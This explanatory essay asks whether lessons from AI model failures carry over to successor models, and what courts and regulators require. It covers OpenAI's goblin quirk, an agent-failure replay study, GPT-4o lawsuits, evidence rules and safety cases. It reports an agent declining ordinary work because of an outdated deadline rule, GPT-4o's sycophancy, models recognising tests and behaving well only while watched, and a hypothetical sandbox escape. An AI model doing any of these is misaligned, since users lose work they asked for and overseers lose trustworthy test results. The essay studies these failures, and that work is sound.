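A new model can inherit a fault from its predecessor before anyone has learned what caused it. GPT-5.5 had different weights from GPT-5.4, but OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to train the new model, so the explanation for the older model's behaviour also helped explain the newer one's. OpenAI published its account less than a week after releasing GPT-5.5, too early to report whether a model trained without the reward and the unfiltered data would still show the behaviour.

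The instruction in Codex was a narrow patch. OpenAI's published command for removing it looks it up under the name gpt-5.5, which suggests that a later model would have the instruction only if someone added it again. In May a writer working on a presentation with ChatGPT still received phrases such as "the spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin", according to TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026). One conversation cannot show how common the habit still was, but such phrases would be unsurprising from a model that had learned the habit before OpenAI found the cause.

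The most lasting benefit may be to OpenAI itself. It says the investigation produced new tools for auditing models' behaviour, which staff can also use on faults unrelated to goblins.

### Replaying old failures on a newer model

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested whether fixes for old failures still made a difference on a newer model. The independent researcher kept job applications, language study and other personal records in a repository, a collection of files with a full history of changes. Three AI agent tools edited it every day. Over six weeks, the researcher recorded 118 failures. For 23 of them, the researcher wrote rules for the agents, for 38 added code such as automatic checks, and for the other 57 just corrected the affected file.

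For the replay, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five failures and made two copies of the repository for each, one as it stood just before the fix and one that differed only by including the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated file counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
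| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Putting a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a risky command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined |

In three of the four tasks that the agent finished, the old failure did not occur even without the fix. But only the task about the reversed decision tested whether the model still needed a rule. In the cover letter task, both copies kept a written ban on dashes, so the replay tested only the additional automatic check. In the task with the unsaved notes, the agent never tried the risky command, so there was nothing to block.

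Three runs are also very few. A failure that does not occur in three runs could still have a true rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, put the dash in one of three letters when the automatic check was missing. A model that did this a third of the time would still write three letters without the dash in about 30% of attempts. The clearest result was three failures out of three without the check and none out of two with it, but even that would occur by chance 10% of the time if the check made no difference.

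More runs would have been affordable, since the 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, 59 runs of one task without its fix would cost about $7. If none failed, that would rule out a failure rate of 5% or more.

The replay cannot show that the three failures were fixed in a newer model, because the original incidents involved Claude Opus models running in another company's agent tool. Sonnet might never have made these mistakes, or the reconstructed task might have lacked whatever triggered them.

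The failure that did return had a different kind of cause. Adding a file made the counts in other documents wrong, whichever model did the work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that such faults come from how a repository changes and that only automatic checks reliably prevent them. That is plausible, but the agent could have searched for the outdated counts and corrected them, and a more careful model might do so. The study can't settle whether one would, because it replayed only one failure of this kind, on one model.

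### Why old rules accumulate

If a developer keeps a rule when switching to a new model and the failure doesn't occur, the rule may still be preventing it or may no longer be needed. The only way to find out is to test the model without the rule.

People add rules after failures, but no comparable event leads them to remove old ones. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in 41 days, even though the researcher cut them by about a third halfway through. Old rules can also cause new problems. One told agents to postpone non-essential work when a deadline was close. During the replay, the agent compared the old deadlines in the files with the current date, decided they were close, and declined to do the fifth task.

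Anthropic found that a workaround for one model was no longer needed with a later one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early when it seemed to be running out of room for text. An engineer got round this by periodically starting a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the engineer no longer used the restarts. Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models, so its size, as well as its being newer, may explain the difference.

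When the engineer then removed many other parts of the software at once, the system performed worse and it was hard to tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time gave clearer answers. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the software to divide its work into stages, but it still built applications with fewer features without a separate agent to plan them first. No one could have told from the new model's release alone which of these two lessons still held.

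In July 2026 Anthropic went much further with Claude Code, its coding agent. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule was to write almost no comments in code. Anthropic had accepted that this rule would sometimes be wrong because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new rule is to match the style of the surrounding code.

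This is good evidence that many of the rules no longer improved ordinary coding, but weaker evidence about rules against rare disasters. Anthropic had given Claude strong guidance partly to avoid worst cases such as deleting files. A model that deleted files only very rarely would probably not delete any during an ordinary evaluation. A developer should therefore require many more test runs before dropping a rule against deleting files than before dropping one about comments, and may reasonably keep an automatic block that has almost no downside.

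Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again. This would give someone a reason to check the rule, though it would not show that the rule was no longer needed.

### Turning a failure into a regression test

Developers can preserve a lesson as a regression test, a saved case they rerun on every new version to check that an old fault has not returned. In the clinic, the engineer would save the request containing "72,5 kg", along with the settings and the correct dose. The old version should fail the test and the corrected version should pass it. If both pass, the test does not detect the fault.

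The engineer would add the baby who weighs 7,5 kg to the test, and perhaps a newborn whose notes, from an English-speaking hospital, give a weight of 3,250 g. The comma in the second weight separates thousands, so a model that had learned to treat every comma as a decimal point would read it as about three grams. Testing both cases lets the developer catch the old fault and also a bad correction of it.

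Some failures are harder to test for because no single answer is wrong. One mention of a goblin in a conversation may be fine, for example. A developer could count creature words in thousands of answers and investigate if a new version used them much more often, but somebody would still have to read the examples to see which uses made sense. OpenAI found that its models overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

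A regression test loses much of its value if the developer trains a model on the saved cases, because the model can learn the answers without losing the fault. Suppose a new version of the dose calculator passes all 20 saved cases but only 13 of 20 that the engineer wrote after training. The saved cases alone would have suggested that the fault was gone, as the blackmail test alone would have for Sonnet 4.5. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some cases out of training and regularly writing new ones. They also need to check the training data for accidental copies of test cases, which can get in through published failures or reused conversations.

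A model may also recognise a test. In a revision to its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) distinguished "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the validity of the test result. OpenAI currently measures metagaming only when it appears in the model's written reasoning, so it may miss cases where the model doesn't write it down.

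Whether a model can recognise a test matters most when the test is of conduct. A model that recognises a test of whether it will exceed its permissions can pass by behaving well only during the test, whereas a model tested on decimal commas still has to read the number correctly. Old scenarios that people have discussed widely may be easy to recognise.

A test can also stop working because something around the model has changed. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay, the agent's refusals did not show whether it still overestimated how long work would take, but a careless tester could have counted them as six passes. Likewise, a goblin test that used only the Nerdy personality would have been of little use for testing ChatGPT after OpenAI retired that setting.

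Developers can use an old failure to test their reviewers as well as their models. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the root cause of a fault in the software around Claude. The faulty changes had passed the company's tests and several human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. During the investigation, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on those changes using Opus 4.7. Such a test remains useful for later reviewers if it also includes harmless changes, since a reviewer that flagged every change would otherwise pass.

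### Applying an explanation to a successor

A regression test shows whether the new model has the old fault, but not whether the fault has the same cause. If the new dose calculator misreads 72,5 kg, the engineer might assume that someone has deleted commas from the training data again. But the data could be fine, and the tool that converts units could be faulty.

Reynolds describes several kinds of evidence that can support extending a result to new cases, and an engineer could use all of them here. The engineer could test the successor directly. Changing the suspected cause, for example by training a small model on data with the commas restored, would show whether that cause could produce the fault. The engineer could also draw on background knowledge, such as whether the team had reused the old data-preparation software, and look for the same fault in a model from a different family.

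Reynolds also warns that evidence from models that share data or lineage may not be independent. If three successive models from one company misread decimal commas, that is strong evidence that the fault persists at that company, but much weaker evidence that all language models misread them, because one piece of software could have caused all three results.

The same caution applies to interpretability, the study of the internal calculations that produce a model's behaviour. Suppose the engineer finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the old model misreads a weight. If the developer trains the successor from scratch, the pattern may be somewhere else or may not exist, so the engineer has to search again, though the same search method can still be useful. The pattern is more likely to survive if the successor is the old model with some further training. In either case,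 the engineer should alter the pattern in the new model and see whether the dose changes.

Written instructions are easier to move between models because they do not depend on one set of weights. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote the rules mainly while working with Claude, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed them unchanged in the two tasks tested. However, a rule may not help even when a model follows it. Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated time in two of three runs with the written rule about time estimates, and in two of three without it.

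### What factories retain when products change

Economists have measured how much of what a manufacturer learns from one product carries over to the next. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied the labour Lockheed needed for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about 226,000 hours, a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then began to rise, even though Lockheed had more experience building them.

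Benkard could explain the rise if experience fades over time and only partly applies to a new variant. The variant in question had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. In the model, the company's experience with it in month *t* is:

N(t) = δ × N(t − 1) + n(t − 1) + λ × m(t − 1)

Here *n* is the number of planes of the new variant built in a month, and *m* is the number of planes of older types built that month. The share of experience that survives from one month to the next is δ, and the share of experience from the older types that applies to the new variant is λ. Benkard estimated λ at about 0.7 and δ at 0.96, which means that 61% of experience survives for a year.

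Suppose a factory has experience worth 100 planes of the older types and has never built the new variant. It would start the variant with experience worth about 70 planes, or 43 if it had first stopped production for a year. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience reduces labour by 35–40%, so without the pause, the first plane of the new variant would need about 25–30% more labour than another plane of an older type. These figures are rough because λ was the least stable of Benkard's estimates.

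Benkard thinks workers held most of the experience. Lockheed lost some of it when people left or changed jobs, and under a union agreement a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into new positions. By contrast, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) found that workers at a car assembly plant were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. Levitt and colleagues consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

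AI developers can choose where to keep a lesson. If only one engineer knows that missing commas caused the overdoses, the company may lose the explanation when that engineer leaves. If the team adds a check to the data-preparation software, it can protect later models even when nobody remembers what happened at the clinic.

The comparison has limits. A saved test or set of weights does not degrade by 4% a month, and a developer can copy it exactly. Lessons about AI models may instead become outdated all at once when a new model arrives. Aircraft makers try to keep their production process stable, and industry executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could reduce productivity by disrupting workers' routines. AI developers change their training methods deliberately and often, so there is no reason to expect 70% of what they learn from one model to apply to the next.

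Benkard also measured labour, which doesn't show whether anyone understood why things went wrong. Workers can become much faster at fitting a badly designed part without anyone finding out what is wrong with the design.

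## Whether replacing a model ends the inquiry in law

Developers can decide how much they need to learn from an old model, but if it harmed someone, courts and regulators may also investigate, even if the developer no longer offers it. The fullest test of this so far is GPT-4o, which OpenAI corrected, replaced, brought back and then retired from ChatGPT. Users and bereaved families are now suing over responses it gave before it was retired.

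### GPT-4o from the April 2025 update to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed it repeatedly under the same name. Researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the users' preferences, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this kind of training can reward flattery.

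On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users began baiting it with absurd questions. One user asked whether they were among the smartest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI first reworded the system prompt to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

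In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. The Decoder describes a harsher account from the New York Times, in which managers overrode an internal team's warning because they prioritised user engagement. In both accounts, somebody at OpenAI had noticed a problem before the release. The rollback only partly solved the problem, because the restored version was still sycophantic.

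OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it. In October he acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. So for several months OpenAI sold access to a replaced model that it knew was causing harm. Moving everyone to GPT-5 might not have removed every danger, since a campaign group's test that autumn found more harmful answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

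In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave low use as the reason, saying that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, while The Decoder said it could be hundreds of thousands. The share was low partly because OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o to paying customers, so most users could not choose it. The figure also measures use in 2026, so it is weak evidence of how many people the model had harmed in 2025.

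The Wall Street Journal reported another reason, according to The Decoder. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. Both reasons could be true, since a company has less to lose by withdrawing a risky model when few people use it. Some users said GPT-4o had helped them, including one man who credited it with talking him out of suicide.

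The retirement was also incomplete. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and the model remained available in the API. OpenAI said ChatGPT's voice mode would continue to run on a separate model with a similar base. The voice model might not share the flattery if it came from later training on users' preferences, but if the fault was in the base model, retiring the text version would not have removed it everywhere.

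### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The day after OpenAI's announcement, a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate a group of lawsuits against the company. Coordination puts similar cases from different courts before one judge, who manages the shared evidence and legal arguments, but it does not decide who is right. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits, but the Superior Court of California's written order, *Order Re* (2026), lists 12. The judge left out one case because he had no confirmation that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

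OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had brought the first case, opposed it. The original request covered eight cases, five of them about deaths. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that all eight involved the same version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o during that month, so "the same version" is too simple. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI rolled back, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. Investigators would have to establish which snapshot each person used and what instructions and saved memories it had. People can also get the model's name wrong. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes a federal judge who called the model "GPT-o4". He presumably meant GPT-4o,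 but OpenAI also had a model called o4-mini.

Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, responded to the retirement in its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026). Its director, Meetali Jain, welcomed it but said OpenAI would still have to answer to the families. She also said it was no coincidence that the announcement came a day before the judge's decision. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August.

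Jain's main point is sound. A claim for compensation concerns what the product was like and what the company did at the time of the injury, and withdrawing the product later does not change either. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died of an overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. The company's spokesperson nevertheless gave the familiar reply that Nelson had used an earlier version of the chatbot that was no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

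OpenAI also said that Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026, had used a model it had since discontinued. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. But OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT the day after she died, so its reply does not address whether it should have been offering the model while she was alive.

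These were statements to journalists, and OpenAI's known arguments in court are different. In the Raine case, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a Florida lawsuit by victims of a mass shooting, it argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

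The second argument could matter greatly, because strict product liability lets an injured person win without proving that the company was careless. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in the California cases. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, because the claims focused on specific design features. Neither argument depends on whether the developer has replaced the model.

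Retiring a model matters more when someone asks a court to order a change. If a plaintiff wanted only to stop OpenAI from offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the company could reply that it had already stopped. US federal courts treat such replies cautiously because a defendant might resume the conduct once the case is over. OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025 shows that a company can reverse a model's retirement.

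Some of the newer claims are not limited to GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged harmful ideas about life and death and failed to alert them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that it is safe. If their account is right, the danger did not end with GPT-4o. But no court has tested the allegations, and to find out whether a later model shared GPT-4o's fault, one would need to know which model Mathias used.

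The litigation is still growing. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the coordinated cases, in which Microsoft is also a defendant (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A related federal case is proceeding separately. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in one week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. By then, OpenAI had released five more main models since GPT-5.2, which was its newest when it retired GPT-4o.

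### What OpenAI has to preserve

US courts expect companies to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise those that destroy it. That duty probably covers GPT-4o's weights, since the plaintiffs claim the model itself was defective. But the February coordination order did not specify what OpenAI had to keep. It paused the cases, except for discussions about evidence the parties had already requested, until a trial judge took over.

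The best-known order to preserve ChatGPT data came from a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other news organisations. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge told OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the publishers wanted it to keep data regardless of relevance. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes how an agreement that October offered a way to end the open-ended duty by limiting the users and regions covered and setting an end date.

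Even a preservation order may not settle what evidence exists or how anyone may use it. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was still denying that it had violated such an order in the copyright litigation, and that it faced sanctions that could stop it from relying on a sample of 20 million chats.

Logs can show what ChatGPT told someone. An expert would need more than the preserved weights to find out whether a different design would have answered differently. They would also need other data, such as anything the system had stored about the user. The API versions of GPT-4o might help, but they may not match the versions that ChatGPT ran.

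### The European rule on altering a system

The EU's AI Act addresses the loss of evidence more directly. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, and investigate them without delay. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

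The wording closely follows the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which would probably cover the clinic's dose calculator. If the calculator harmed a patient and the engineer wanted to retrain it on data with the commas restored, the developer would have to tell the authorities before overwriting the faulty version.

This duty is less strict than a ban on repairs, because the provider must inform the authorities but the paragraph does not require it to wait for their permission. The duty applies to alterations made as part of an investigation, so it is unclear whether it would cover a provider that replaced the model only because a better one was ready. The same article requires corrective action, and delaying a safety fix to preserve evidence could lead to more injuries.

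The conflict between preserving evidence and making repairs is easier to resolve with software than with a damaged machine. The developer can make an exact copy of the faulty model and its surrounding software, then repair the version people are using. Storing the copy costs money, and personal data in the logs needs protection, but investigators can examine the old version without leaving the public exposed to it.

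Article 73(6) is limited mainly by its scope and timing. The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The rule can have little practical effect on a system until those duties apply to it. Even then, it might not cover a case like GPT-4o, because a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents under Article 55, but that article has no equivalent rule about altering the model.

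### Whether a later fix can prove an earlier fault

A developer might hesitate to fix a model if plaintiffs could use the fix as proof that the old version was defective. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this worry. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect in a product or the need for a warning.

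Suppose a patient who received a ten-fold overdose sues the clinic's software supplier in federal court. The supplier added its 300 kg filter after the injury, so Rule 407 prevents the patient from using the filter to prove that the product was defective. If the supplier argued that such a filter had not been feasible, the patient could use the filter to show that it had been.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. A later improvement is not an admission of fault, because the injury could still have been an accident. More importantly, courts should not discourage people from making things safer. The rule therefore does not support the idea that a fix makes an old failure irrelevant. The patient can still sue and use other evidence to prove the defect.

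The coordinated GPT-4o cases are in California's courts, which have a different rule. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars using later fixes to prove negligence. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the section does not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence from one plaintiff.

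| What the plaintiff wants the later fix to prove | Federal court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| The company was negligent | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The product was defective, in a strict liability claim | Not allowed | May be allowed |
| A safer design was feasible, if the company denies it | May be allowed | May be allowed |

The California plaintiffs might therefore be able to use improvements in GPT-5 as evidence that GPT-4o was defective, if they can show that the improvements would have made the injuries less likely, but a plaintiff in federal court generally could not. Neither rule excludes evidence of changes made before an injury, so Wan's parents could point to changes that OpenAI made in 2025 and argue that the company already knew how to offer a safer model when their daughter died in 2026.

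Rule 407 may also have the unintended effect of discouraging root-cause analysis, because it encourages developers to repair faults much more than to explain them. Many federal courts have held that the rule covers the fix but not a company's own report on what went wrong. Lawyers can sometimes keep such a report confidential, but a company cannot count on it. A developer that adds a filter and writes nothing down leaves plaintiffs little to use, while one that traces the fault to deleted commas may have produced their best evidence.

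### Tesla's software update and the recall rules

Car regulation offers a precedent for products that a company can change remotely. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Tesla cars using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The following month, Tesla sent out a software update that helped its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark.

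On 12 October, NHTSA wrote to Tesla asking why it had not filed a recall. The agency's position was that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, as it would for a physical repair. Owners do not have to take their cars anywhere for such an update, but the notice still matters because the manufacturer has to describe the defect, explain how it identified it, and tell the owners.

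Within weeks, Tesla filed a recall of nearly 12,000 cars for a separate software fault that had caused false collision warnings, although it had already corrected the fault remotely. NHTSA continued investigating Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's checks that drivers were paying attention, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

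If a similar rule had applied to chatbots, OpenAI would still have had to file a notice even though it rolled back GPT-4o's April 2025 update, and a regulator could have asked whether the restored version was safe. OpenAI voluntarily published an account of the update, but no regulator had to assess the result.

The comparison has limits. NHTSA can legally demand information and order recalls, and the United States has no equivalent system for chatbots. People can also agree more easily that a car should not hit a fire engine than on how much flattery makes a chatbot defective. And a recall requires a remedy, which may work even if no one has established the root cause. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has objected to calling a software update a "recall". If regulators used the word for every minor correction, people might start to ignore the serious ones.

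### Triggers for disclosure and new tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for deciding when a change to a deployed AI system should create new duties. They argue that existing frameworks use terms such as "material change" without defining them clearly, and suggest three kinds of trigger:

- **Capability:** the provider would have to evaluate the system again if its scores on a set of tests moved beyond a threshold, if it refused noticeably more or fewer requests on a fixed safety test, or if it gained a dangerous ability.
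- **Drift:** the provider would have to update its documentation if the system's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a set amount.
- **Component:** the provider would have to disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools or routing rules within a fixed period.

Applied to the April 2025 update, the drift trigger would probably have detected the change in GPT-4o's tone, but would have required only new documentation. The capability trigger would have required a full evaluation only if something the tests measured had changed enough, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. The component trigger would have required OpenAI to disclose its emergency change to the system prompt. The proposal would have left a better record of those few days, but might not have prevented the release.

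Disclosing a change takes little work, but regulators could receive too many disclosures to manage. OpenAI releases about 12 versions of Codex a week, so if each one changed a relevant component, that product alone would generate more than 600 disclosures a year. Regulators would need a way to find the few that mattered. Full evaluations take far more work, and a low threshold for requiring them could delay useful corrections.

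The best objection is that providers would learn to stay below the thresholds, since a company could keep its scores steady on the chosen tests while the model changed in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which would only reduce the problem. Their numerical thresholds are only examples, so someone would still have to decide how much change is too much. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because a company's terms of use could otherwise discourage the people best placed to notice a change.

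### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply earlier, before a developer continued a frontier training run. It calls for the developer to document a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the developer can continue safely. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil already use safety cases.

The main attraction of a safety case for root-cause learning is that an unexplained failure would leave a visible gap in the argument. Suppose a model has escaped its sandbox and the developer wants to train a successor in a similar way. The developer would have to explain why another escape is unlikely or why it would do little damage. Showing that another escape is unlikely would usually require some understanding of what caused the first. But the developer could argue that damage would be limited by relying entirely on stronger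 containment, so a safety case would not guarantee an explanation of the original failure.

The proposal also fits poorly with the harm attributed to GPT-4o. The April 2025 update adjusted an existing product, so a rule about frontier training might not have covered it. Even if it had, a safety case concerned mainly with loss of control or dangerous capabilities could have omitted the risk of the model flattering vulnerable people.

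Requiring a safety case would mostly delay training and take up skilled staff's time. If preparing and reviewing the case held up training for two weeks, once for each main release, the delay would take up about a fifth of OpenAI's average 67-day interval between releases. The developer could do some of the work while training continued, but reviewers would then have less power to stop the training.

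The most serious objection is that the company making the argument wants to continue. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AI developer with a release date and a promising model could easily make the same mistake.

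An independent reviewer with the authority to refuse would reduce this risk. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for something closer to that. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that he wanted a temporary injunction to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails. This would give outsiders more power than a safety case that the developer writes and judges. But a court would have to decide which guardrails were independent and adequate, and a judge may be poorly placed to assess a training run.

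### Keeping an incident open

Regulators could also keep an incident open until the developer shows that its cause is absent from the successor model. This is a possibility rather than an established proposal for AI, but the US National Transportation Safety Board does something similar. It makes recommendations after accidents, tracks each recommendation until the board closes it, and records whether the response was acceptable.

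In the clinic, the incident would stay open after the developer replaced the dose calculator. The developer would have to identify the deleted commas, show that the new training data contained them, and test the new model on weights such as 72,5 kg and 7,5 kg. If it replaced the model again before finishing, it would have to do the same for the next version. This would address the worry that each release gives the developer a reason to stop investigating the previous one.

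The work would be harder for GPT-4o. Some of the alleged harm developed over weeks of conversation, so repeating a single question would be a poor test. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which could help. But the developer would need hundreds of these conversations to show that a failure had become rare, and someone qualified would have to judge the answers. Simulated users also may not behave like people in distress.

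The best objection is that some causes may never be found. OpenAI could not explain why an unreleased Astra model had inserted unrelated instructions into its own summaries. A strict rule would keep such an incident open indefinitely. Blocking new releases while an incident was open could delay a much safer successor, but if open incidents had no consequences, developers could let them accumulate.

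A workable version would probably apply only to deaths and other serious harm, and would let an independent reviewer close an incident as unexplained. Before the reviewer did so, the developer would have to measure how often the successor failed in the same way, and preserve the old version in case better methods of investigation became available. This gives up the guarantee that the cause is gone, but it keeps a new release from closing the incident automatically.

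Developers might also report fewer incidents if every report led to a long investigation whose findings plaintiffs could use. Congress addressed a similar problem in transport by barring NTSB accident reports from lawsuits for damages, though courts can still admit factual evidence gathered by the agency's investigators. Similar protection could make AI developers more willing to explain their failures. But the families suing over GPT-4o could not then use the official analysis of what caused the failure, and would have to pay their own experts to repeat the work, probably with less access to the model.
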